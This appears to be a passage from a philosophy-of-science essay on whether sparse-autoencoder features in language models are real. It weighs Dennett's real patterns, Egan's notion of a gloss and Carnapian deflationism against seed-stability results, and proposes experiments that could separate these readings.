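Empiricists have more difficulty saying what is unobservable in a network. Van Fraassen counts as observable only what people can perceive without instruments, which would exclude activations, though nobody doubts the numbers on the screen. It is more useful to draw the line between the numbers and what they stand for, so that an empiricist could believe every measurement and remain agnostic about what it represents.

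### Patterns and purposes

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett took a position between realism about patterns and the view that they are useful fictions. He argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item list. The description may contain errors, and people may reasonably differ over how much error to accept for the sake of brevity. Two people can therefore find different but equally real patterns in the same data.

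This fits sparse autoencoders well, because they trade accuracy for brevity. Lim and colleagues' lists for GPT-2 each had 12,288 entries, and 64 of those entries were used to describe each activation, which consists of 768 numbers. If every number takes 16 bits, the original activation takes 12,288 bits. The shorter description needs 64 coefficients of 16 bits and 64 labels of 14 bits to identify the entries, or 1,920 bits in total. That is less than a sixth of the original, though the description is only approximate and the figure excludes storing the list itself once. If another run produces a list with different entries that saves as much space with as little error, Dennett would have no reason to call only one set of entries real.

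He also required patterns to be useful for prediction, which sometimes favours one list over another. If no red triangles appeared during training, the list of combinations may have no entry for them, but the list of colours and shapes already has both parts and so captures a pattern that the first list misses. However, a compact description of activations can be mostly a description of the text, as the networks with random weights suggest.

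In "How to Think about Mental Content" (2014), the philosopher of cognitive science Frances Egan argues that the core of a theory of the mind specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Describing one of the mechanism's internal states as representing an edge or a fly adds what she calls a gloss. In her view, scientists choose the gloss to suit their explanatory purposes, such as showing how the computation helps an animal in its normal surroundings, and no deeper fact makes one gloss the correct one.

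The Othello network fits her view. In the mathematical account, the later layers combine certain activations to score each move. "Mine" and "yours" are the better gloss for explaining this scoring, but a commentator who wants to tell spectators what the network has registered may prefer "black" and "white". The mathematics constrains both glosses, so a researcher can't say that the same activations represent the weather. Drayson mentions Rosa Cao's similar view that what counts as a representation depends partly on our interests and partly on the tools we use to detect it.

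Egan's view is mainly about content, so it doesn't determine which directions to gloss. Two autoencoders can produce different directions before anyone has named them. Egan's view is therefore compatible with realism about directions, and a researcher might hold that stable directions are found in the network but that investigators choose their names.

A deflationist who follows Carnap can go further and say that two different lists of features may both be correct, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, each correct by the rules of its own scale. An entry can be a feature by the rules of one autoencoder and be missing from another's list. On this view, the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is a reason to say which list one is using, as people do with temperatures, but not a reason to deny that features exist. The comparison is imperfect because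 a simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit exactly, while no such formula converts one autoencoder's list into another's, and the lists may support different predictions about the network.

### Whether a feature has to explain anything

Even a deflationist can't judge every noun by the same rules. Thomasson doesn't require properties to explain anything, but she doesn't extend that exemption to things such as electrons. Researchers sometimes use "feature" merely to label a group of texts that activate the same direction, and a list of features then only has to sort texts conveniently. But they also say that a model gave a certain answer *because* a feature was active, and they plan to change the model's behaviour by changing the feature. In that use, the word "feature" applies only to something that helps explain what the model does.

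If "spider feature" just means "the direction that makes the model write about spiders", citing the feature can't explain why the model writes about spiders. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in Gurnee and colleagues' experiment was more informative because it changed the number of legs in the model's answer, which the definition alone did not guarantee.

Under Katherine Hawley's test, which Thomasson adapts, a claim gets credit for a theory's prediction only if the theory could not have made the prediction without it and no sensible alternative would have supported the prediction equally well. Applied to sparse autoencoders, the second condition separates stable entries from unstable ones. If a rival list contains the same entry, switching lists does not provide an alternative to it. But if another run describes the same region with different axes and predicts the network's behaviour equally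 well, the credit belongs to the region, which both descriptions rely on, rather than to any individual axis.

A deflationist who accepts that "feature" is an explanatory term should therefore be more selective than the comparison with temperature scales suggests. Several lists of features can be correct as catalogues, but a list helps explain what the network does only where it agrees with the others or predicts better than they do.

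### Results that would separate the readings

A useful experiment would compare two autoencoders that rebuild a network's activations equally well but divide a shared region differently. Researchers would change the activations along each autoencoder's axes, and along random directions in the same region, and compare the effects on new texts. If changes along one autoencoder's axes had distinctive effects, such as altering a single kind of prediction, that would be evidence that the network itself uses those axes. If every direction in the region gave equally orderly results, the network's unit would be the region, and the axes would be the investigator's choice. Gerasimov and colleagues did not settle this, because they deleted random sets of entries to measure how much the sets mattered.

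If realism about a single list is right, different seeds, texts and methods should also converge as autoencoders improve. The evidence is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that many directions remain in longer lists, and they recommend letting autoencoders use more entries at once where the limit has been too strict. Lim and colleagues found that going from 64 to 256 active entries nearly eliminated the agreement between seeds. Both could be right if each network has a correct number of active entries and 256 was far above it for Pythia-70m. Peng and colleagues' theory would gain support if researchers could estimate that number in advance and agreement between seeds then peaked there. If agreement peaked at unrelated settings, or never came close to complete, the view that several lists are equally correct would be more plausible.

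Neither experiment would decide between a realist and a constructive empiricist. If every method converged on one list of features and every intervention had the predicted effect, the realist would conclude that the network contains those features. The empiricist would rely on the list just as heavily but stay agnostic about whether the network contains them. Egan could likewise accept the directions and still regard their names as a gloss.
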